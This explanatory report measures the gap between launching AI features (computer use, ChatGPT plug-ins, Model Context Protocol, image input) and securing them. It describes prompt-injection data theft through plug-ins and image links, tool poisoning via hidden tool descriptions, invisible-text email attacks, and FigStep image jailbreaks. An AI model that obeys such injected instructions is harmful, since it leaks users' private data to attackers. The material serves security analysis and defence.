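# The gap between launching a new AI modality and securing it

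## What is being measured: release, first attack and effective mitigation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened its computer use feature to outside developers on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Two days later, Martin (2024) published an attack on it in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*. The date of effective mitigation is still provisional. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which an automated attacker succeeded on 0.54% of its attempts.

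A modality is a way for an AI system to take in, produce or act on information. One example is computer use, in which a model reads a screen through screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Since 2023 developers have added images, speech, video, software tools and computer use to models that began with text. Each addition gives outsiders new ways to influence the model, and some also give the model new ways to do damage. How long a new modality stays open to attack depends heavily on which events mark the start and end of that period.

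### How a model learns to refuse, and two ways around it

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that point it will continue a request for help with a fraud much as it continues anything else, so developers then train it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones they preferred. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, describe these two stages as the focus of defensive work on language models at the time.

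Safety training changes what a model tends to do but leaves most of its capabilities in place. For its July 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 to run a simulated social-media campaign to depress turnout for a candidate. A variant with reduced safety training scored a median of 23.5 points out of 32, while the fully trained model refused. The fully trained model does not refuse every harmful task, however. Across 112 such tasks on an isolated test computer, it refused 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.70% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

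A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Liu and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for inputs x that maximise the expected value of S_harm(M(x)), where M is the model and S_harm scores how harmful its output is. The inputs must also satisfy S_tox(x) < ε, where S_tox scores how openly toxic an input looks and ε is the threshold for avoiding the filters. A new modality widens the set of inputs the attacker can search. It also adds an encoder, which turns a picture or a recording into numbers the language model can process. A harmful request may arrive through the encoder in a form that safety training on text never covered.

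In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or an image, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants an email summarised, where the email contains hidden instructions to send out the organisation's recent internal messages. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using legitimate powers that the outsider lacks. Martin applied the term to computer use.

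A jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, and if it harms anyone, it is usually a third party. A prompt injection instead harms the user, who did nothing wrong and may never notice.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in what counts as a fix. A jailbreaker's request is harmful in itself, so better refusal training can in principle catch it, as can a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs. An injected instruction may be ordinary. "Forward this file" is wrong only because of who wrote it, and Martin noted that models struggle to tell a user's instructions from other people's. Developers therefore also build defences outside the model. Anthropic runs probes in many of its products to inspect incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction, and in some it adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the model's output.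 A fix must also leave the product usable. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 5 (92.37% against 89.00%) but completed fewer legitimate ones (91.55% against 99.82%).

Anthropic treated prompt injection and deliberate misuse as separate risks from the start. In *Developing a computer use model*, the company told developers to take precautions against prompt injection and described its own classifiers for catching users who misused the feature on purpose. Results on the two risks can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared as agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). It did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the same document, although Anthropic added that it was more likely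 than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their aim. It is specific to the attacker and system tested, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate is still a "meaningful risk" when it published a figure of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser in November 2025.

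Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, that chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Presumably some test scenarios resist almost any number of attempts while others break quickly.

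Results also depend on the unit in which successful attacks are counted. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes giving an attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 in all. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore had fewer successful attacks but more scenarios in which an attack succeeded, though the numbers are too small for either ranking to mean much. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents assist with illegal tasks and counted a case as a success if any one of up to ten attack strategies worked. A rate calculated that way is not comparable with a rate per attempt.

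Test results also depend on the attacker's skill. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may handle familiar patterns and fail on a new one. Adaptive attacks, which are redesigned with knowledge of the defence, provide a more informative test. Anthropic mainly uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its attacks over many rounds.

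### The three dates

Let R be the date of release, A the date of the first published attack and M the date of effective mitigation. The attack lag is A − R, the mitigation lag is M − A, and the exposure window is M − R. The two lags add up to the window:

(A − R) + (M − A) = M − R

The dates in this table are invented, and the intervals are in days.

| Invented launch | R | A | M | Attack lag | Mitigation lag | Exposure window |
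|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack follows release | 1 March 2024 | 11 March 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 10 | 365 | 375 |
| Attack precedes release | 2 March 2024 | 1 February 2024 | 29 August 2024 | −30 | 210 | 180 |
| Protection precedes release | 11 May 2024 | 1 February 2024 | 1 May 2024 | −100 | 90 | −10 |

A negative attack lag can arise when researchers with early access publish an attack before the public can use the feature. The developer then has advance warning, here 30 days, and the mitigation lag is longer than the public's exposure. If protection comes before release, the window is negative and the public never has access to the unprotected feature. A launch gate, which is a safety test that a product must pass before release, is meant to achieve this.

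The identity separates two lags that have different causes. The attack lag depends on how easy the attack is and how many capable people look for it. A short attack lag is not necessarily bad, since publishing an attack early can also start the repair early. The mitigation lag depends mostly on how hard the defence is to build and how much effort the developer puts in.

### Rules for dating

Release means the first day outsiders could use the feature, whether or not the developer calls it a beta. Announcements and limited previews have separate dates because a company may demonstrate a feature months before outsiders can use it, and a preview for chosen testers exposes few people.

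An attack counts only if it works on the new modality itself. A typed jailbreak that still works after a chatbot gains a voice does not count as an attack on speech. An attack on another system with the same modality, such as an open research model, shows that the weakness was publicly known, so its date belongs beside that of the first attack on the product. An attack's date is the day it was published. If that day is unclear, a dated reference to the attack can show the latest it could have been. For example, in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked computer use and wrote only that the feature had been released "a few days ago". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) linked to it on 25 October, so it was published by that date.

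A mitigation counts as effective if a published test shows that adaptive attacks succeed in at most 5% of attempts, and if no published report in the next six months shows the same class of attack returning. M is the date of the test. The share of scenarios broken should be reported alongside the attempt rate wherever the developer gives it.

A fix that stops one reported attack but leaves variants working does not meet this standard. Claude, for example, refused Martin's original version of the attack on computer use but carried out a modified one. Improvement alone does not meet the standard either. In August 2025 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks against its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called the lower number "a catastrophic failure rate".

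Both thresholds are choices. With a 15% limit, the 11.2% rate from August 2025 would pass. With a 5% limit, only the 1.4% rate that Anthropic published that November passes, and with a 1% limit neither does. The 5% limit is fairly lenient. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 5% chance of success on each try would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Someone protecting valuable data could reasonably insist on 1%, and would then date M later or not at all.

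The case for a waiting period rests on Opus 5's results on coding tasks. In July 2026, the Shade attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. When Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios, the old one succeeded on 2.68% of attempts and the new one on 90.93%, or 18.21% with probes switched on. Anthropic thinks the test favors the new attacker more than real conditions would, because it trains on the same scenarios and gets 200 tries at each. Even so, a system that had passed comfortably in July was far outside the limit two months later.

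Test results can also change because the testers made a mistake. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason at length before acting. In July, Opus 5's computer-use rate without such reasoning was 0.39%. In September, with the settings corrected and some requests passing to an older model as they do in Anthropic's products, the rate was 3.57%, about nine times higher but still under 5%.

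In the July results, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios with the full safeguards on, and The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in the browser. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a smaller version of the test in September either, with 110 scenarios. But Anthropic explained in September that testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones. Shade's coding attacks have a similar limitation, because Gray Swan trains the attacker on earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on the latest. On a strict reading of "adaptive", somebody would have to redesign the attacks for the current model and its safeguards before a result of zero could establish M.

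Six months is also longer than many models stay current; Opus 5.5, for example, followed Opus 5 by about two months. The product therefore has to stay protected for the full six months, even if the model running it changes. A test from July 2026 cannot complete its waiting period until January 2027, so cases from the second half of 2026 can only be provisional.

### Missing dates

For some modalities, nobody has yet published a test that would establish M. Statisticians call these cases censored, because the interval's minimum length is known but its full length is not. Leaving them out and averaging the rest makes the gap look shorter than it is, because the slowest repairs are the most likely to be unfinished.

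In another invented example, three of five launches reached effective mitigation 100, 200 and 300 days after the first attack, and the other two still lack it after 700 and 900 days. The three finished cases have a mean and median of 200 days. Including the two open cases at their current lengths raises the mean to 440 days, which is a minimum because both are still growing. The median rises to 300 days, which is exact because both open cases will stay above 300 however long they last.

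Talokar and colleagues handled the same problem within a single test. They measured how many strategies an attacker needed before the first jailbreak. If ten strategies all failed, they kept the case and recorded the number only as above ten. This method, survival analysis, also works for counting days and can be used to forecast future launches. Attack lags need the same treatment, because a modality with no published attack may not have attracted attention yet.

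Public records also miss unannounced events. Criminals have no reason to publish a working attack, and a researcher may report one privately and wait for the repair. The true first attack may therefore be earlier than A. If so, the measured attack lag is too long and the measured mitigation lag is too short by the same number of days. The exposure window is unaffected because A cancels out when the two lags are added.

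Silent fixes have the opposite effect, making both the mitigation lag and the exposure window look longer than they were. A developer may install a good defence but publish a test of it months later or never, so M is recorded late or not at all. This especially affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic's repeated tests make it unusually easy to date changes in its products' defences, including when they got worse, while a competitor that publishes nothing has no M, however good its protection is.

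## Tool use, 2023 to 2025: plug-ins, connectors and shared tool protocols

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the main attack on tool use, indirect prompt injection, before most people could use a chatbot with tools. The first version appeared in February 2023, a month before OpenAI introduced plug-ins for ChatGPT.

Much of the researchers' evidence came from mock applications they had built before comparable products existed. Their chat program could search the web, open pages, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, so nothing reached a real system. In one demonstration, instructions in an incoming email made the program forward them to the user's contacts, where another model might read them. In another, the program saved part of an attack in its notes. When the user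 asked it to read those notes in a later session, the attack compromised the program again.

They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, through text hidden in a web page that the user had open. The hidden text specified a goal but no persuasion techniques, and Bing Chat generated its own to coax a supposed journalist into giving a name and following a link. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar text worked when it was in a web page. The demonstration was public by 1 March, when Willison linked to it. The researchers showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, was much less effective inside larger programs.

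### The first thefts through plug-ins

A plug-in let ChatGPT call an outside service, for example to search for flights or read a user's email. OpenAI introduced the feature on 23 March 2023 for a small group of users and developers from a waiting list (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI reported in its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, that its testers had found ways for plug-ins without safeguards to perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent emails.

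OpenAI's own browsing plug-in could fetch pages but could not submit forms, which ruled out purchases and similar transactions. OpenAI wrote that this restriction reduced some risks without eliminating them. One remaining risk is that a page request can leak data, because a web address can contain almost any text and the server that receives the request can record it.

The wider public release began on 12 May, according to *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023). Three days later, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (2023) linked to an attack by Rehberger, who later attacked Claude's computer use. The post describes how ChatGPT followed instructions at the end of a video's transcript when a user asked a plug-in to summarise the video.

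That demonstration was harmless, but Rehberger's next one stole private data. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (19 May 2023) describes the attack. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page through a plug-in called WebPilot. The page contains instructions to fetch the user's latest email through another plug-in, made by the automation company Zapier, and summarise it. ChatGPT then adds the summary to a web address on the attacker's server and opens it with WebPilot. Willison called this the first working theft of private data through plug-ins that he had seen.

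Zapier responded by making users confirm such actions while logged in. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger noted that the login mattered because an attacker could tell ChatGPT to click an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. He also argued that, by default, one plug-in should not be able to trigger another. Zapier could not make that change for every plug-in, and Rehberger hoped OpenAI would offer a general solution.

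Two years later, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) named the combination behind this theft. An agent is vulnerable to data exfiltration, in which private data is sent to an attacker, if it can access private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and send information out. In the email theft, Gmail held the private data, the web page supplied the attacker's text, and WebPilot sent the data out by opening a web address.

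Removing any one of these capabilities stops the theft, but it does not stop every injection. An agent that cannot send data out may still be able to delete a file or buy a plane ticket. Removing a capability also takes away something users want, since an email assistant is useful largely because it can see private messages from strangers.

### Leaks through image links

ChatGPT could leak data even without plug-ins. Its answers could include image links written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the user's browser fetched those images automatically. An injected instruction could therefore make the model put private text into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the browser would send the text there without a click from the user.

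Roman Samoilenko found this leak at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* recounts that he reported it to OpenAI on 9 April and warned that plug-ins would let attackers exploit it remotely. OpenAI replied that the image behaviour was a feature and that it planned no changes.

By 21 December 2023, OpenAI had partly fixed the data leak in ChatGPT. The web version now used an OpenAI service to check that an image's address was safe before loading the image. When Rehberger tested the change for Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the iPhone app still lacked this check. Even on the web, he could get data out slowly by giving each letter and digit its own image address. Nine of the 36 addresses got through.

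Other companies had the same flaw and took anything from two weeks to several months to fix it.

| Product | Reported to the company | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | by 21 December 2023, in part | up to 256 |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 |
| Writer.com | 29 November 2023 | by 18 December 2023 | up to 19 |
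| Google NotebookLM | December 2023 | 18 April 2024 | about 110 to 140 |

The speed of these repairs had little to do with technical difficulty. Anthropic fixed its leak by making the user click before an image appeared (Embrace The Red, *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*). Microsoft limited Bing Chat's images to a few trusted domains (Embrace The Red, *Bing Chat*). Writer, which sells AI writing tools to businesses, at first told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue.

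Attackers could also get around lists of trusted domains. Google restricted images in its Bard chatbot to its own domains, but one of those domains runs scripts that anyone can write. The AI company Writer trusted a hosting service that anyone can rent. Willison recorded both cases in late 2023 and linked to other people's reports of the same kind of leak in Amazon Q, GitHub Copilot Chat and Google AI Studio during 2024. In *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (2025), he reported another in the chatbot of the code-hosting company GitLab. In September 2025, researchers showed that Salesforce's agent still trusted an expired domain, which they had bought.

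The security company Tenable found a similar hole in ChatGPT's safety check, which always approved links from bing.com, including links that redirect to other sites. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), Tenable reported the problem to OpenAI on 10 December 2024. It was still open on 4 March 2025, almost two years after Rehberger first reported the leak.

### A shared protocol for tools

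Plug-ins worked only with ChatGPT. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting any AI assistant to outside data and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents the protocol as a replacement for building a separate connection to every data source. A program called a server provides tools and a written description of each one, and the assistant's model chooses a tool based on those descriptions.

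The core of the first specification did not include authentication, which establishes who is connecting, or authorization, which determines what they may do. Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024) said that developers could arrange their own and that the protocol's maintainers were considering ways to add them later.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers added an authorization framework on 26 March 2025, 121 days after the protocol's release, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The framework uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it a password. The accompanying specification made the framework optional. In June, the maintainers required assistants to state which server an access token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another, according to that month's changelog.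 Authorization as a whole was still optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), published on 25 November, a year after the release.

On 1 April 2025, six days after the maintainers added authorization, the security company Invariant Labs published Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's *MCP Security Notification*, which described an attack it called tool poisoning. A malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the full description, but the user normally sees only a short version. Authorization could not have stopped this attack, because it can confirm that the user chose to connect to the server but not whether the server's descriptions can be trusted.

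The researchers offered Cursor, a popular coding assistant, a tool presented as a way to add two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files, including the keys that give access to other computers, and to pass their contents along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user for permission before running the tool, but its dialog did not show the stolen key.

A further experiment connected Cursor to a legitimate email server and a malicious one. The malicious server's description included a false claim that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then used the legitimate email tool to send the user's emails to the attacker, even though the user had named another recipient. A malicious server could also show harmless descriptions until the user approved it, then change them.

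Invariant recommended showing users the full tool descriptions, checking that they had not changed since approval, and controlling how data moves between servers. It sells software for controlling this data flow, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but its experiments are specific enough to be credible despite that interest.

Many of the protocol's risks come from combinations of tools that no single company controls. A user can install one tool that reads private files, another that reads public messages and a third that opens web addresses. Willison pointed out that a vendor can close a leak in its own product but cannot protect people who assemble the dangerous combination themselves. In August 2025, he reported that the security firm Zenity had shown that a malicious support ticket could make Cursor leak a secret access token. Cursor's maker called this a known issue and advised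 users to connect only to servers with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow when a tool is meant to read messages from customers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were more than 10,000 public servers by 2026.

### Connectors: EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Large companies also built their own connections to email and files. Microsoft put Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on a company's messages and documents, on general sale to large businesses in November 2023. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a Copilot flaw they named EchoLeak. An attacker's text could make Copilot gather private data and place it in the address of a link. This was a variant of the leak that other vendors had been repairing since 2023. Willison noted that Microsoft had deployed a fix by the time the flaw became public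 in June, about five months after Aim Labs reported it.

In February 2025, OpenAI introduced Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. It could also search a user's Gmail. The security firm Radware found that when a user asked the agent for a summary, a single email with invisible text could make it collect personal details from the inbox and send them to an attacker. Radware reported this flaw, ShadowLeak, on 18 June. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

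ShadowLeak bypassed the image-link defences because the agent opened the attacker's address itself, from OpenAI's servers. The user's browser loaded no suspicious image, and their employer would have seen no unusual traffic on its own network. Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw in practice.

Radware then found the ZombieAgent flaw in ChatGPT's connectors, which link the chatbot to email, calendars and cloud storage. The connectors left beta in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. People had already been using the beta, so they were exposed before December. An attack could save itself in ChatGPT's memory or spread through the victim's inbox. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated both on their mock email program almost three years earlier.

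### Ranking instructions, separating data and closing the way out

Every product in this history passes the user's request and the attacker's text to the model as one sequence of words. OpenAI tried to teach the model which of those words to obey. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) ranked instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then anything that arrived through a tool.

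They trained the model on conflicts between these levels. If a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a request to answer in Spanish, the training examples showed the model following it. If it conflicted, the examples showed the answer the model would have given without the instruction. They always treated instructions inside a web page or other tool output as conflicting. The researchers reported a 63% improvement in defence against attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions, which is a different threat from a poisoned email.

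This training makes the model less likely to obey injected text but doesn't prevent it entirely. The model still has to infer from the text it receives whether something is an instruction and who wrote it. Willison argued that even a filter that stops 95% of attacks fails by web security standards.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes CaMeL, a design that does not depend on the model's judgement in the same way. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. A separate model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action.

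Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The program already contains the steps "read the calendar" and "email the manager", so a malicious calendar entry may corrupt the text of the email but cannot add a step that searches the inbox. If the program has to look up the manager's address in an untrusted document, the software tracks where the address came from and can block private data from being sent to it.

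The separation makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for a system without the defence. The loss could be larger in everyday use, where someone has to write the rules and many tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way. An agent told to "do whatever this email asks" cannot plan its steps before it has read the email. CaMeL restricts the agent's actions, but an attacker can still corrupt the content of a summary.

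Willison considered CaMeL the first credible solution he had seen to some of these problems, but noted that it does not help people who combine tools themselves. He also reviewed a paper in which researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations set out six such designs, all of which limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. The researchers thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences relied on current language models.

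A narrower approach is to restrict the ways data can leave. In September 2025, Anthropic released a web-fetching tool that would open only addresses already in the conversation, for example in the user's message or a search result, and not ones the model had composed itself. Willison thought this rule gave strong protection against the usual method of data theft, although in July 2026 he described how a researcher had evaded it by offering Claude a separate link for each letter. Rehberger had used much the same idea against ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in 2026, also restricts how data can leave.

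### How published defences held up

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

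The group adapted its attacks in several ways. It used the model's internal calculations to find effective wording. It also used reinforcement learning and an automated search that kept the most promising attempts and varied them. The group also ran a competition in which more than 500 people together broke every defence they faced.

The 12 defences included prompts that warn the model about injections, filters that look for malicious text, and training, close to OpenAI's ranking method, that teaches a model to ignore instructions in its data. CaMeL was not tested. Some of the defences were meant for jailbreaks, so the overall result is not an attack success rate for tool use. The attackers also had more time and computing power than most criminals would spend on one target. Still, the study is good evidence that the original near-zero results were a poor guide to how the defences would perform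 against a determined attacker.

### The three dates in December 2025

ChatGPT plug-ins had their wider release on 12 May 2023, and the first published attack came by 15 May, an attack lag of three days. The lag is 53 days if counted from the limited release on 23 March. The Bing Chat demonstration had already shown the weakness publicly at least 22 days before the limited release and 72 days before the wider one.

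Tool use still had no date of effective mitigation at the end of 2025. Zapier's confirmation step and the fixes for image links, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent addressed specific weaknesses. CaMeL had performed well as a research system, but no company had published a test showing that a major product met the 5% standard. OpenAI had retired plug-ins by then, but the case remains open because its connectors gave ChatGPT the same combination of access to private accounts and outside text.

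| Case | Release | First published attack | Effective mitigation | Attack lag | Mitigation lag on 31 December 2025 | Exposure window on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plug-ins and connectors | 12 May 2023 | 15 May 2023 | none | 3 days | at least 961 days | at least 964 days |
| Model Context Protocol | 25 November 2024 | 1 April 2025 (tool poisoning) | none | 127 days | at least 274 days | at least 401 days |

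The protocol's attack lag may be longer partly because few people used the protocol in its first months. The measured lag is also an upper limit, since someone may have published a different attack on the protocol before Invariant described tool poisoning.

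## Images, from September 2023

Researchers began publishing attacks on image input about three months before OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload pictures. They worked on open models, whose internals anyone can download, because OpenAI and Google had not yet released their own image features. In June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, in which they altered the pixels of images until four open systems produced abuse that they normally avoided. The attack worked every time. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes a similar finding by Qi and colleagues. In September, Bailey and colleagues published *Image hijacking*, about images that control a model's behaviour.

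### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Llama, the open model behind several of these systems, had a list of 32,000, so an attacker who controls 30 tokens can write about 10^135 strings. The attacker can only replace one token with another, and cannot move a token slightly towards another to check whether the change helps.

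There are even more possible images, but pixels can change by tiny amounts, and this gives the attacker a direction to follow. Suppose the attacker wants the model's answer to begin with the harmful words t. The task is to find the image x that minimises

L(x) = −log P(t | x, q)

where q is the typed question and P(t | x, q) is the probability that the answer begins with t. Differentiating L shows how a small change in each pixel would alter that probability. The attacker adjusts all the pixels accordingly, recalculates and repeats. Carlini and colleagues allowed at most 500 rounds. They needed to control only the opening, because a model that began with harmful text went on in the same way.

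Their text attacks did much worse. With 30 tokens to choose, the better method succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a version of Llama with safety training. To find out whether Vicuna was strong or the attack was weak, the researchers tried the same methods on an older model, GPT-2, using test cases where they already knew a working string existed. The better method found one in 11% of these cases. The low success rate on text was therefore partly due to poor search methods, and Carlini and colleagues predicted that better ones would break text-only models too.

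The image attack requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI does not publish, so outsiders could not run it directly on GPT-4. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained a listed toxic word, even if it gave no useful help with a crime. When an altered image got a model to explain how to get away with murder, the advice was poor.

*Abusing Images and Sounds* (July 2023) applied the same kind of optimisation to prompt injection. The altered image carried an instruction but looked much the same, and the model could still answer questions about it. A user who received such an image would have little reason to suspect it.

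The most technical way to attack a model through an image is to optimise the image's pixels. An attacker can also write an instruction in the picture in ordinary letters, or a user can submit a forbidden request as a picture of text, hoping the model will not refuse it. The last two methods require no access to the model's internals, and people soon used both against OpenAI's product.

### Six months of limited access

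OpenAI announced image input for GPT-4 in March 2023 but held back the general release until September. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was tested in between. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people, tried it with nearly 200 users from March to early August. By September its test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested about 25,000 image descriptions a day. More than a thousand other testers used GPT-4V over three months. OpenAI sampled their requests from July and August to see how often people asked it to identify someone, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs.

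OpenAI had also read some of the research on image attacks, since the system card cites Qi and colleagues. It turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether they would work as images. The launch version and its refusal system together refused 100% of a set of prohibited requests shown as screenshots, which was OpenAI's target. The company also replaced harmful words in typed requests with pictures, such as a knife for "kill", and trained the model to refuse the resulting prompts. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in the company's tests. OpenAI used software to extract any text from uploaded images and pass it to the moderation system that already scored typed text.

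All of these measures were aimed at users who ask for something prohibited. OpenAI reported no test of instructions planted in a picture by someone else, although Greshake and colleagues had already demonstrated the equivalent attack with web pages. It also reported no test of optimised pixels, the subject of the paper by Qi and colleagues. Outside experts did look for weaknesses specific to images. In the system card's example, GPT-4V was shown several state flags and asked where to move, and it favoured whichever flag came first. OpenAI expected wider use to reveal many more such weaknesses.

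OpenAI announced the release of GPT-4V on 25 September 2023. Paying ChatGPT users were to receive it over two weeks, according to *GPT-4V(ision) System Cardをざっくり訳した* (2023), a Japanese programmer's post from the same day. Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision* reports that developers could not build GPT-4V into their own products until OpenAI's announcement of 6 November.

### Instructions written in pictures

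Users had published several working attacks by 14 October, when Willison (2023) collected three of them in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. In the simplest, Meet Patel asked GPT-4V to describe an image that contained a written instruction to say hello instead, and it said hello. Riley Goodside hid an instruction in off-white text on a white background, so that the image looked blank to a person. GPT-4V followed the instruction, claiming not to know what the text said and mentioning a sale at a cosmetics shop.

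Rehberger's attack was more serious because it sent private text to his server. His picture showed a cartoon robot whose speech bubbles contained instructions for the model to summarise the conversation and put the summary in an image link. He had reported the same leak to OpenAI in April, and Willison was surprised that it still worked.

The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* describes a more practical use by Daniel Feldman, who hid in a CV an instruction to recommend hiring the candidate. Feldman said the trick did not always work and depended on exactly where he placed the words. None of these users measured a success rate, so the demonstrations show only that the attacks were possible.

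Moderating the text in images was poorly suited to stopping these attacks, because a sentence about a cosmetics sale contains nothing prohibited. OpenAI's partial check on image links that December made Rehberger's kind of theft harder but did not stop the model from following instructions written in a picture.

### FigStep and harmful requests drawn as text

The Decoder also reported an early jailbreak. GPT-4V was supposed to avoid describing people in photographs, but when Andrew Burkard presented a photograph of OpenAI's executives as a painting, the model made fun of them. In *FigStep*, first posted in November, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) studied image jailbreaks systematically. They reworded a forbidden question as a statement, put that text in an image, and added a typed request, harmless on its own, to complete what the image showed.

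The researchers used GPT-4 to write 500 questions on ten prohibited topics, then asked six open models each question five times. The attack counted as a success if people judged any of the five answers harmful. It succeeded on 82.5% of questions on average, compared with 44.8% when they typed the questions instead.

The averages hide important differences between models. One version of MiniGPT-4 was built on a Llama 2 model with strict safety training, and its rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. CogVLM's rate rose even more, from 8.2% to 87%. But CogVLM often failed to understand typed questions at all, so its low starting rate was not a sign of good safety training.

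A control experiment gives better evidence that the picture itself made the difference. For 50 of the questions, the researchers typed all the words that FigStep would have split between the picture and the text box. The typed version succeeded on 60%, 30% and 0% of the questions for three models, compared with 92%, 90% and 82% when part of the wording was in a picture. In two of the three models, harmless and prohibited questions produced clearly different internal representations when typed, but overlapping ones when shown as pictures. The models could read the pictures, but their safety training on text had not carried over to them.

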